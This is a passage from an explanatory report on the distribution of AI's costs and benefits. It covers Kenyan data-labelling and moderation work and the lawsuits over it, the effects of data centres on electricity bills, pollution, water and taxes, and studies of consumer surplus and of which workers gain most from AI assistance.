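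Two lawsuits grew out of Sama's work for Facebook. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, over working conditions. In 2023 about 185 moderators sued over losing their jobs, which they call retaliation for complaining. They want $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear a case against a company that is not registered in Kenya. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024, after mediation had failed. In February 2026 the employment court postponed its next ruling in both cases, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

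The appeal matters beyond these plaintiffs because it means that a foreign client cannot escape a Kenyan court just by using a contractor. But the judges have not decided whether Meta owes the moderators anything. That question is more urgent now that Sama is closing and selling its assets, as *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported. If Sama has little left to pay with, the moderators will depend on Meta. The same month, the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, demanded compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026).

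### What surveys and contracts show

Two recent surveys cover more people than the press investigations did. Pidoux and colleagues worked with the African Content Moderators Union, which sent a questionnaire through its network and received 81 replies, nearly all from moderators. Of the 63 who answered about contract length, 49 had contracts of a year or less, or none at all. Of the 56 who stated their pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, while Kenya's average was $590. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025, 120 of whom labelled data. The most common pay was $200–300 a month.

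Both groups of researchers recruited workers through organisations that campaign for them. In the first sample, 83% were unemployed when they answered. People with grievances were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages do not describe data workers as a whole. The pay figures are more reliable than the complaints because they broadly agree with the companies' own documents.

In Wilson and colleagues' survey, 89 of the 134 had seen graphic material at work, 60 of them daily, and those who saw more of it earned no more. Bonuses like Sama's $70 therefore seem not to have been general practice. In the moderators' survey, 54 of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work reported high emotional stress, and 47 reported a lack of psychological support. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day labelling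 pornography and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association.

In the 2023 lawsuit, a Nairobi psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former moderators. Because he examined people who were suing and had no comparison group of similar Kenyans in other jobs, the diagnoses cannot show how often the work causes the illness. They are still good evidence that the harm went beyond disliking an unpleasant job. Facebook had already agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to American moderators over similar claims.

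Many workers also describe losing work without warning. In the moderators' survey, 47 of 63 named sudden termination as a problem. Remotasks, a platform run by the American company Scale AI, left Kenya in March 2024, and workers complained that it had been closing accounts just before payday, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenyans who trained OpenAI models decry low pay, poor working conditions*. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*, one moderator says her employer put her "on the bench" and never called her back. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, American data workers report low wages, unpaid training and sudden loss of access to tasks, although they also value the flexible hours.

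Secrecy clauses help explain why evidence is scarce. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) got around these clauses with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which lets people request the data a company holds on them. Five former moderators requested their files from Sama and Teleperformance, which both have offices in the EU. The companies took months to answer, and one worker never received a contract.

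The files show that Teleperformance hired two content moderators as customer service representatives. A Sama job description did not include the words "content moderation" or warn about traumatic material. Sama renewed one moderator's contract twice for a year, then for one week, then for three months. Its non-disclosure agreements bound workers for five years after they left, and defined confidential information broadly enough to cover their own hours and targets. Five people's files cannot show how common such terms are, but the documents came from the employers, so this evidence does not depend on workers' memories.

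Other workers are now using the same law. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints accusing Scale AI of spying on people who train models (Euronews, *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?*, 2026).

### Lawyers at $400 an hour

As models improved, developers needed corrections that only specialists could make. Recruiters now offer lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Outsource Accelerator, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports hourly rates of $250 for dermatologists and $150 for poets. A few specialists earn as much as $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

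These rates can make contractors' incomes look higher than they are. Mercor says that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and pays out about $2 million a day. At $86 an hour, that covers about 23,000 hours of work a day, or eight hours each for some 2,900 people. Most of the 30,000 must therefore work very little or not at all on a typical day. Projects last weeks or months, and the contractors may be training models to do their own jobs.

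Still, this market weakens the critics' claim that developers underpay everybody who trains their models. Developers pay well when a worker has good alternatives. An American lawyer would refuse $2 an hour, but a graduate in Nairobi may accept it, since Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% among Kenyans aged 15 to 34. Education alone does not explain the pay gap. The moderators' union leaders who worked with Pidoux and colleagues all hold degrees, and Sama's job description asked for close knowledge of local politics and society. Mercor itself advertises rates as low as $10 for bilingual experts, and 80% of the contractors it hired in 2025 live in the United States.

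The workforce has split by pay, and the well-paid workers are mostly American. The new jobs therefore fit the critics' broader claim that AI's gains go to well-placed people.

Nobody knows how many people work in each part. Pidoux and colleagues found no official statistics on data workers in Africa. They mapped 17 contracting firms operating in 43 African countries, but they list one firm as having more than 3 million employees, which cannot be a count of data workers. Sacra estimates that Scale AI has about 300,000 contractors, but people who have signed up may do little or no work. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.9 million Kenyans in digital labour, which includes many gig workers who never label data. Without better figures, nobody can say what share of data workers earn $2 an hour, or how much it would cost developers to pay them more.

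### What the companies reply

Sama's main defence is that it paid well by local standards. According to BigDATAwire, the company said it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage and well above a living wage. But Kenya's minimum wage varies by job. When the OpenAI project ran, the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, and junior labellers earned $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax. Their pay before tax was probably close to a receptionist's minimum.

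The critics' comparison with average Kenyan pay is also imperfect, because such averages usually cover formal jobs and most Kenyans work informally for less. For many workers the realistic alternative was probably a worse-paid job or none, so the defence is partly convincing on pay. It does not answer the complaints about trauma or secrecy. Sama also said that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. Vota (2026) questions this claim in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. Even if the claim is accurate, many young people earn more after four years anyway, so the figure shows Sama's effect only if the incomes of similar people who never worked there rose less.

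Companies also point to codes of conduct. Facebook said it requires contractors to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that Sama offered individual counselling and let workers refuse any task without penalty, and that pay and counselling were Sama's responsibility. A developer that relies on such assurances may not find out when they are false. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists several independent standards, including those of Fairwork, a research project that scores employers, but all are voluntary. Outside scrutiny evidently improved conditions at Sama for a time. Fairwork at first gave the company no points. Sama then made 24 changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but fell back to 3 in the next review.

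The argument that withdrawing the work hurts workers has the best evidence. When Sama ended the OpenAI project early, it moved most of the labellers to lower-paid work without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. "For us, it was a way to provide for our families," one labeller recalled telling managers. Sama cut about 200 more jobs when it stopped moderating content for Facebook. The company once employed over 3,000 people in Kenya and now blames lawsuits for its collapse, although it has an obvious interest in blaming its critics.

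The argument that bad jobs are better than no jobs is a good one against boycotts but a poor one against better pay. Doubling a junior labeller's take-home pay would have added at most $1.44, plus tax, to a price of $12.50 an hour. On contracts worth about $200,000, the increase would have been roughly $23,000 before tax. Investors would soon value OpenAI at $29 billion, so cost alone did not force a choice between bad jobs and none.

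A contractor that raises its price alone may lose the work to a rival in another country. Clients could prevent this by requiring every bidder to pay workers better. Workers are also trying to prevent it by organising across borders. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes a new initiative, Data Workers United, that aims to connect them and support their labour disputes.

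## Electricity bills, water, air and tax revenue around data centres

Unlike data labellers, people who live near a data centre or buy power from the same grid usually have no contract with a firm in the AI business, but data centres can still leave them worse off through their electricity bills, health, water supply and taxes. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) puts data centres' share of US electricity at about 4.5% in 2024 and cites a projection of 9–17% by 2030. AI drives much of the growth, but data centres also run online shops, film streaming and office software, so figures for data centres overstate the effects of AI alone.

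### How a utility's spending reaches households

In many states one regulated utility owns both the power plants and the lines in its area. When a company asks it to connect a data centre, the utility may have to build a substation, a transmission line or a power plant. It raises the money from lenders and shareholders, then asks the state regulator to let it recover the cost, plus a profit, from its customers over several decades. The regulator divides the total among residential, commercial and industrial customers, typically according to how much power each class uses and what it costs to serve, as Latitude Media explains. The utility then turns each class's share into a rate.

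Households can end up paying part of the cost of supplying a data centre even if everybody follows these rules. A regulator may charge a new transmission line to all classes of customer because the line carries power for everybody. A data centre may also use much less power than its owner ordered, or close before customers have paid off the power plant built to supply it. The utility has little reason to question an optimistic forecast of demand, since it earns its profit on what it builds.

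Suppose a utility's plants and lines cost $500 million a year and it sells 5 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, so customers pay 10 cents per kWh for them. A data centre then orders 4 billion kWh a year, and the utility takes on $200 million a year in new costs to serve it. Under the ordinary tariff, every customer pays the same rate for each kWh they use. Under the large-user tariff, the data centre must pay at least 85% of its planned bill, however little power it uses. The example leaves out fuel costs.

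| Case | Data centre pays | Other customers pay | Other customers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $0 | $500 million | 10.0 cents |
| Uses all the power it ordered | $311 million | $389 million | 7.8 cents |
| Uses a quarter, ordinary tariff | $117 million | $583 million | 11.7 cents |
| Never opens, ordinary tariff | $0 | $700 million | 14.0 cents |
| Uses a quarter or never opens, large-user tariff | $264 million | $436 million | 8.7 cents |

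If the data centre opens as planned, everybody gains, because the new equipment costs 5 cents per kWh and the old equipment costs 10. If it never opens, a household that uses 10,000 kWh a year pays $400 more under the ordinary tariff and about $130 less under the large-user tariff. The large-user tariff protects other customers only while the contract is in force and the company survives. If the utility needs 30 years to pay off the plant and the data centre leaves after 15, the other customers pay 14 cents per kWh after that. Regulators therefore often ask for collateral and exit fees as well.

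Minimum payments do not protect other customers if the new equipment is expensive. If it cost $600 million a year, or 15 cents per kWh, everyone's rate would rise to 12.2 cents and other customers would pay $111 million a year more, even if the data centre opened on time and used all the power it ordered. To prevent that, the regulator would have to put the data centre in its own rate class and charge it the full $600 million.

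In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff that requires new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years. The requests in AEP Ohio's queue then fell from about 30 gigawatts (GW) to 13 GW. Some of the companies that withdrew may have gone to other states, but many had probably never meant to build everything they asked for.

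### Capacity prices on the PJM grid

A data centre can also raise its neighbours' bills through wholesale markets, even if their own utility builds nothing. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, holds auctions in which it pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available when demand peaks. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) says the aim is to buy a target level of reserves at the lowest cost. Every accepted plant in an area receives the same price, which depends on the most expensive offer PJM needs.

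Suppose power plants offer 100 units of capacity at $50 each, and any further unit costs $300. Customers who need 99 units pay $4,950. If a data centre adds two units, PJM has to accept an offer at $300, which sets the price for all 101 units, and the total bill rises to $30,300. The data centre pays $600 of that, while the other customers pay $24,750 more than before for the same 99 units.

Actual prices have jumped similarly. Each megawatt of capacity cost $28.92 a day for the year that began in June 2024 and $269.92 for the following year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The next three auctions cleared between $325 and $334 because temporary caps stopped prices from going higher. In PJM's own simulation of the July 2026 auction without a cap, reported by Power Magazine, the price is $554.72 and customers pay $29.7 billion instead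 of $16.4 billion. The cap protects customers, but it reduces the reward for building new plants and covers only one more yearly auction.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets, estimates what customers would have paid without data centres. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion, or 38%, to data-centre demand. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%. In the first half of 2026, the effect was $11.11 per megawatt-hour, or 9.7% of the wholesale price of power. A household that uses 900 kWh a month would pay about $10 a month more if its supplier passed on the whole amount.

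That is a substantial cost but not the main reason for the recent rise in prices. The wholesale price rose by $38.34 in a year, from $76.16 to $114.50, and most of the increase came from the price of energy itself, which was highest in January. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centres have also raised energy and transmission costs, which the $11.11 does not include. PJM (2026) stresses that capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are only part of a household's bill.

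Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion was for facilities not yet built, Utility Dive reported. If some never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed. In November 2026 the monitor and several states' ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it takes data centres out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

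SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, blames PJM instead. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, argue that errors in the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations can be largely right. When supply is tight, a small change in demand or in the calculated need moves the price a long way, so removing either the data centres or the modelling errors would cut the bill sharply. Adding the two estimates would therefore count some of the same dollars twice.

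Capacity payments go to the owners of power plants, many of which were running long before the AI boom. Most of the cost is therefore a transfer from customers to those owners, not an external cost. The higher price may eventually lead to new plants and lower bills, but households pay it in the meantime.

### When new demand lowers bills

Before 2025, data centres seem to have made electricity slightly cheaper for American households. Lines and substations cost about the same however much power flows through them, so a large new customer can reduce everybody else's share. According to EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund, new demand lowers average prices if serving it costs less than the system's current average, and raises them if it costs more. In EPRI's worked example, rates fell when serving the data centre cost 5 cents per kWh and rose when it cost 15.

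Watten and Blanford, who work at EPRI, and Bistline compared residential electricity prices across US states from 2015 to 2024. Companies may build data centres where they expect cheap power, so a simple comparison could mislead. The economists therefore predicted each state's data-centre capacity from the length of interstate highways planned for it in 1947. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and data centres follow the cables, and planners in 1947 could not have known today's power prices. The economists estimate that residential prices fell by about 0.4% for every 10% increase in data-centre capacity.

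They also calculate that data centres lowered the average customer's rate by 6% between 2019 and 2024. That looks too high, because it uses their estimate for the whole decade. Their estimate for 2019–24 alone is half as large, which would make the reduction about 3%. They found no effect when they looked only at year-to-year price changes. Because the highway plan never changes, they also could not fully separate its effect from other lasting differences between states. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group likewise found that real prices fell in the states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024, mainly because utilities were spending on maintenance rather than on new demand.

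The consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites two findings that point the other way. The Berkeley Lab pattern did not hold in the PJM region, and a Georgia Tech working paper found a small rise in rates in some counties after their first data centre arrived. Timing explains much of the difference, because the EPRI data end in 2024 and PJM customers began paying the higher capacity prices in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that their result could reverse if gas turbines and transformers run short, or if data centres order power and never use it.

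*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the Texas grid in 2030 with all 371 announced data-centre projects in operation, 38.9 GW in total. With 2023 weather, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kWh in the summer half of the year, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh a month. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and new transmission lines for the rest. The increase would be 0.92 cents if companies could build gas plants beside the data centres, and 1.87 cents if data centres paid nothing towards the new lines.

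Zhou and colleagues say these are not forecasts. Companies will probably not build every announced project, and in the model the wholesale part of the increase falls by about a third if they build three-quarters of the total. The split between wholesale prices and lines matters more than the exact figure. A regulator can make a data centre pay for every line it needs, but households will still pay more if the data centre's demand pushes up the market price of power.

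Data centres can also delay new housing. According to Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the power network operator in West London warned some housing developers in 2022 that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. Data centres had taken much of the spare capacity, although population growth and the switch to electric heating and cars also contributed. In Ireland, where data centres use 22% of all electricity, the regulator now requires new ones to provide generation or storage to match their demand.

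### Air pollution

A data centre causes air pollution at the power plants that supply it, which burn gas or coal and are often hundreds of miles away, and on its own site, where it runs diesel generators or gas turbines. Both sources release nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone and fine particles. The particles enter the lungs and blood and cause asthma attacks, heart disease and early deaths. Economists call this harm an external cost because it falls on third parties.

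Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues made the best-known national estimate in *The Unpaid Toll* (2024). They calculated the emissions from data centres' power use and generators, then used a US Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate where the pollution would travel, how many people it would harm and the dollar value of that harm. They put the cost at more than $20 billion a year by 2030. The burden per household could be 200 times higher in the worst-affected communities, many of them poor, than in the least affected.

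The total depends heavily on forecasts and assumptions. Most of it comes from the value that US agencies place on preventing one death, more than $10 million. It also rises and falls with forecast power demand, and it would shrink if utilities closed coal plants sooner. For diesel generators in northern Virginia, the researchers assumed emissions at 10% of what the permits allow and estimated a health cost of $220–300 million a year. At 5%, the cost would be half as large. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which advises the state's lawmakers, reported in 2024 that data centres produced about 4% of the region's nitrogen oxides and very little of its particle pollution.

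Gas turbines that run all day are a bigger local problem than generators that run in emergencies. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI began powering a data centre in Memphis with gas turbines, near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had heavy industry. The company had no air permits for the turbines and said temporary equipment did not need them. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines in 2025, before the county issued a permit for 15. Using satellite data, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79%. The city's own tests in June 2025 found no dangerous levels, but they covered only two days and did not measure ozone. Neither result shows what residents breathed over a year, which would take permanent monitors at ground level.

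### Water

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, and power plants evaporate more to generate the electricity they use. Berkeley Lab researchers estimated that US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, and more than ten times as much through their power supply. The direct use equals roughly 0.1% of what American public water systems withdraw. Google said in 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini chatbot uses 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, objected that this figure leaves out the water that power plants use.

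National averages are a poor guide to water use in a small town or a dry region. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The city had gone to court to keep a newspaper from publishing the figure, which Google regarded as a trade secret. JLARC found that most data centres in Virginia use no more water than a large office building, though a few use far more.

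A data centre's local effects depend largely on its design. In February 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the permit for a Google data centre in Santiago because the environmental assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Marciniak reports that Google then withdrew the design and announced an air-cooled one. Air cooling uses more electricity, so it can reduce the strain on local wells while adding to the strain on the power grid.

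### Tax exemptions and local income

More than 30 US states exempt data centres from sales tax on equipment. Because companies replace costly processors every few years, the lost tax revenue grows with the AI boom. Texas raised its estimate of the exemption's cost for 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years, according to Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns for tighter control of subsidies.

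Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, has studied the return on its sales tax exemption for them most closely. JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, estimated that the exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. It also estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs and adds $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy, mostly through construction. The state therefore gave up about $12,500 in tax per job per year if every job depends on the exemption, or $25,000 if half of them do. It got back 48 cents in other taxes for each dollar it gave up.

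Data centres create far fewer permanent jobs than construction jobs. JLARC reported that a typical data centre employs about 50 people once it opens, compared with about 1,500 on site at the height of construction. Good Jobs First calculated in 2016 that eleven large subsidy deals had cost an average of $1.95 million per job. That figure is so high because it counts mainly permanent jobs and adds up many years of subsidy. Construction wages benefit the local area, but only as long as companies keep building there.

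Data centres often benefit county budgets more than state budgets. In five Virginia localities with established data centres, the industry provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. Loudoun County, outside Washington, has used the money to cut its tax rate on homes, and the data centres add no pupils to its schools. But the state's tax exemption for data centres costs taxpayers across Virginia, while most of the property tax they pay stays in a few counties.

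A state loses no revenue by exempting a data centre that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and JLARC concluded in 2019 that this was true of 90% of the investment that received Virginia's exemption. That estimate also shows why exemptions are a bad deal for the country as a whole. A data centre that moves from Ohio to Virginia for a tax break brings no new jobs to the United States, and one of the two states loses revenue. A state that drops its exemption alone risks losing data centres to other states, so the companies keep most of the benefit.

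### What the companies have promised

Several companies have promised to keep their power costs off other people's bills. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would pay rates high enough to cover its costs and would not ask towns for property tax cuts. Anthropic said in February that it would pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and cover power price increases caused by its demand. On 4 March seven large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House.

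A customer whose bill rises cannot sue under the pledge, because it is voluntary and carries no penalties. Its promises bind companies only where a state has turned them into tariffs, which regulators can enforce, or contracts, which utilities can enforce. Virginia's regulator has approved a tariff for Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, that starts in 2027. It requires the largest users to pay for at least 85% of the delivery capacity and 60% of the generation they order, for 14 years. A 2025 Oregon law puts data centres in a separate customer class with contracts of at least ten years. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have also sought minimum bills or long contracts, according to Watten and colleagues.

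These tariffs cover equipment that a utility builds for a data centre, but do little about wholesale prices, which cause most of the increase in the Texas model. Bowring says that companies cannot keep the White House pledge under PJM's current rules, because every customer in an area pays the same capacity price. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Anthropic's promise covers price effects, but somebody has to estimate them first, and the estimates could differ widely, as the dispute between the monitor and SemiAnalysis shows.

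PJM has proposed a one-off "backstop" auction to buy the capacity it lacks. PJM acknowledged in its filing that the plan will protect households only if states stop utilities from shifting the cost to them, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026). PJM testified to Ohio lawmakers in May that states had committed to charging data centres. Each state would still have to write that into its own rules.

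### Opposition, moratoria and state laws

Opponents blocked or delayed 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, as many projects as in all of 2025. These figures come from the tracking project Data Center Watch, cited in Lichtenberg's *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (2026). Some of these projects will go ahead later or elsewhere. In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own area. The share who believe that data centres raise electricity bills rose from 43% in January to nearly 60% in July, according to polls by Politico. That belief is correct for the PJM region, but in most of the country the best evidence up to 2024 points the other way.

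Many towns and cities have passed moratoria on data centres, and in July New York became the first state to pass one on large data centres. By August, Democratic candidates in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania were running advertisements against data centres. The credit agency Morningstar DBRS has warned that this opposition could make data-centre projects riskier to lend to, which would raise the companies' costs.

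A moratorium on new data centres reliably keeps out their noise, fumes and wells, but also their construction work and tax revenue. It is less effective against high electricity bills, especially in a state that shares its electricity market with others. New York has its own grid operator, so a statewide ban can hold down demand across its whole market. New Jersey shares PJM's market with Virginia and Ohio, so its households would keep paying for the capacity that data centres in those states need even if New Jersey never approved another one.

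## What users gain, and which users

Most people who use a chatbot chose to, and economists treat such a choice as evidence of a gain. The case that AI's gains are broad therefore starts with the number of users. OpenAI alone counts about a billion. According to survey figures in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), 56% of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2025. Few of them pay for it themselves. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the card transactions of 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% paid for a major AI service in April 2026.

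Supporters add that AI often helps the weakest performers most. This would be a change from earlier office technology, which tended to favour people with more education.

### How economists value a free product

Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. The price of a free product doesn't show what it is worth, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested how much money users would accept to give up AI tools. In March 2026 they offered each of 1,908 American users a sum to go without all AI tools for a month. A computer picked the sum at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and the user could only accept or refuse.

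Plotting the share of users who refuse each amount gives a demand curve. The amount that half of users would refuse is the median value, and the area under the curve up to $500 is the mean. The economists multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12 months to get a yearly total.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
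| US users aged 18–64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value to users at $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth in the total came from new users.

The mean is about eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. These two numbers roughly determine the shape of the fitted curve. On that curve, the three in ten users who would refuse $100 a month to give up AI hold about nine-tenths of the total surplus, while half of users would give it up for $138 a year or less. How often people use AI predicts its value to them better than anything else. The median value is $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. Among AI users, income matters only a little, and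 a college degree makes no clear difference.

These figures are uncertain because nobody in the survey actually lost access, and people may answer a hypothetical question carelessly. The sample also probably contains too many keen users, because a quarter of respondents had a paid subscription, compared with 2.9% of consumers in the card data, although employers pay for some subscriptions. But 12% of respondents refused even the maximum offer of $500, so the survey understates what AI is worth to them.

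The answers also depend on what everybody else is doing. A freelance programmer might refuse $500 to give up AI because her rivals would keep using it. Her answer reflects what she would lose by giving it up alone, which can be much more than she gained when everybody got it. In a 2023 study of American college students, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average TikTok user wanted $59 to leave for a month if others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not ask AI users an equivalent question. The effect is probably weaker for AI, because AI can help a person even if nobody else uses it, but it may be large for people who use AI to compete for work or grades.

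### How much of the value developers keep

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Everyone else got the rest, mostly through lower prices. By his estimate, innovators captured about 7% at first, then lost roughly a fifth of that share each year as rivals caught up. Economists who write about AI often cite this result, and some, including Collis, round the innovators' share to 3%.

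The early figures for AI look similar. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, while four leading developers earned about $7 billion in US revenue from it, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). That revenue was about 7% of the two sums combined. Collis and Brynjolfsson's 2026 paper compares the $172 billion with $14.2 billion of worldwide revenue, and the same calculation gives about 8%.

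But Nordhaus measured profit above a normal return, not revenue. Developers spend much of their revenue on chips and electricity, and a developer that loses money has a negative gain on his measure. The $14.2 billion also comes from a forecast for 2025, and developers' sales have grown since then. The consumer figures leave out most of what businesses gain from AI, which may be a larger sum.

Competition explains why developers have captured so little of the value that consumers get from chatbots. A user may want $124.50 to give up every chatbot but almost nothing to give up one of them, because the others are free and nearly as good. Egan and colleagues found that only 20–45% of paying customers stay with the same provider for a year, and that more of them switch when a developer releases a major new model. They expect consumers to keep a large share of the value unless one company's models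 become much better than the others.

Nordhaus's estimate therefore fits consumer chatbots fairly well so far. But it is an average for a whole economy over half a century, which can include industries where a few sellers kept far more. It also doesn't show how the other 98% is divided. A client who pays less for a translation counts as a winner in such an estimate, even if the translator has lost her income.

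### Studies in which weaker performers gained most

The best-known evidence comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the economists compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with it solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced and least skilled solved about 30% more. Leigh (2026) reports in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

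The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, and it passed their methods on to beginners. The best agents themselves became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

All of these agents did the same job, so the study could not show whether AI helps people with less education to catch up. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. Each received an email from a fictional boss about a business in trouble, such as a cafeteria, along with a report that contained a chart and a table. They had to explain the problem and propose a solution. A random half had access to an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI.

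The table shows average scores in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. Zero is the average for less educated people without AI, and a person one standard deviation above it would score higher than roughly five in six of that group.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, without AI | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Main task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
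| Later questions, people who had not had AI | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later questions, people who had had AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

AI removed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people in the main task. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it. Cruces and colleagues used an AI model to grade the answers, but two students who graded a tenth of them by hand gave marks very similar to the model's.

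On the later questions, the less educated group kept only about a seventh of its improvement, so most of the gain depended on the tool. The people who kept the most had relied heavily on the assistant and spent a long time on the task. Those who relied on it but finished quickly did no better afterwards than people who had barely used it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because people chose how long to spend.

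### Studies in which stronger performers gained most

Cruces and colleagues also list several contrary results. In an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, an AI business adviser raised the profits and revenues of those who were already doing well and lowered those of the others, so the average hardly changed. In data on more than 160,000 programmers, the gains were mainly among experienced ones. At a university debating competition, the more able students gained more.

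The likely reason is that these people had to judge the AI's advice. In the Argentine experiment, the assistant already had the report, and a good reply needed no outside knowledge. A Kenyan shopkeeper who asks how to raise profits gets a dozen plausible suggestions and has to know which suit the shop.

David Autor, an economist at MIT, previously suggested that AI could let people with less training do work that used to require an expert. He now calls AI a "skill-disequalizer" for young workers and warns them about "the illusion of competence", according to *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His concern follows a three-month experiment with patent drafters, reported in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026). A young lawyer with AI may produce a draft that looks like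 an expert's without being able to tell whether it is any good.

Both patterns can appear in one profession. EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026) reports on a study of academic economists by Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang. Where exposure to AI was greater, economists without research assistants were less far behind those who had them, but juniors were further behind their seniors. Juniors used AI more heavily, so the seniors' lead came from getting more out of it. The study compares people whose exposure differed for many reasons, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment.

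### Who uses AI

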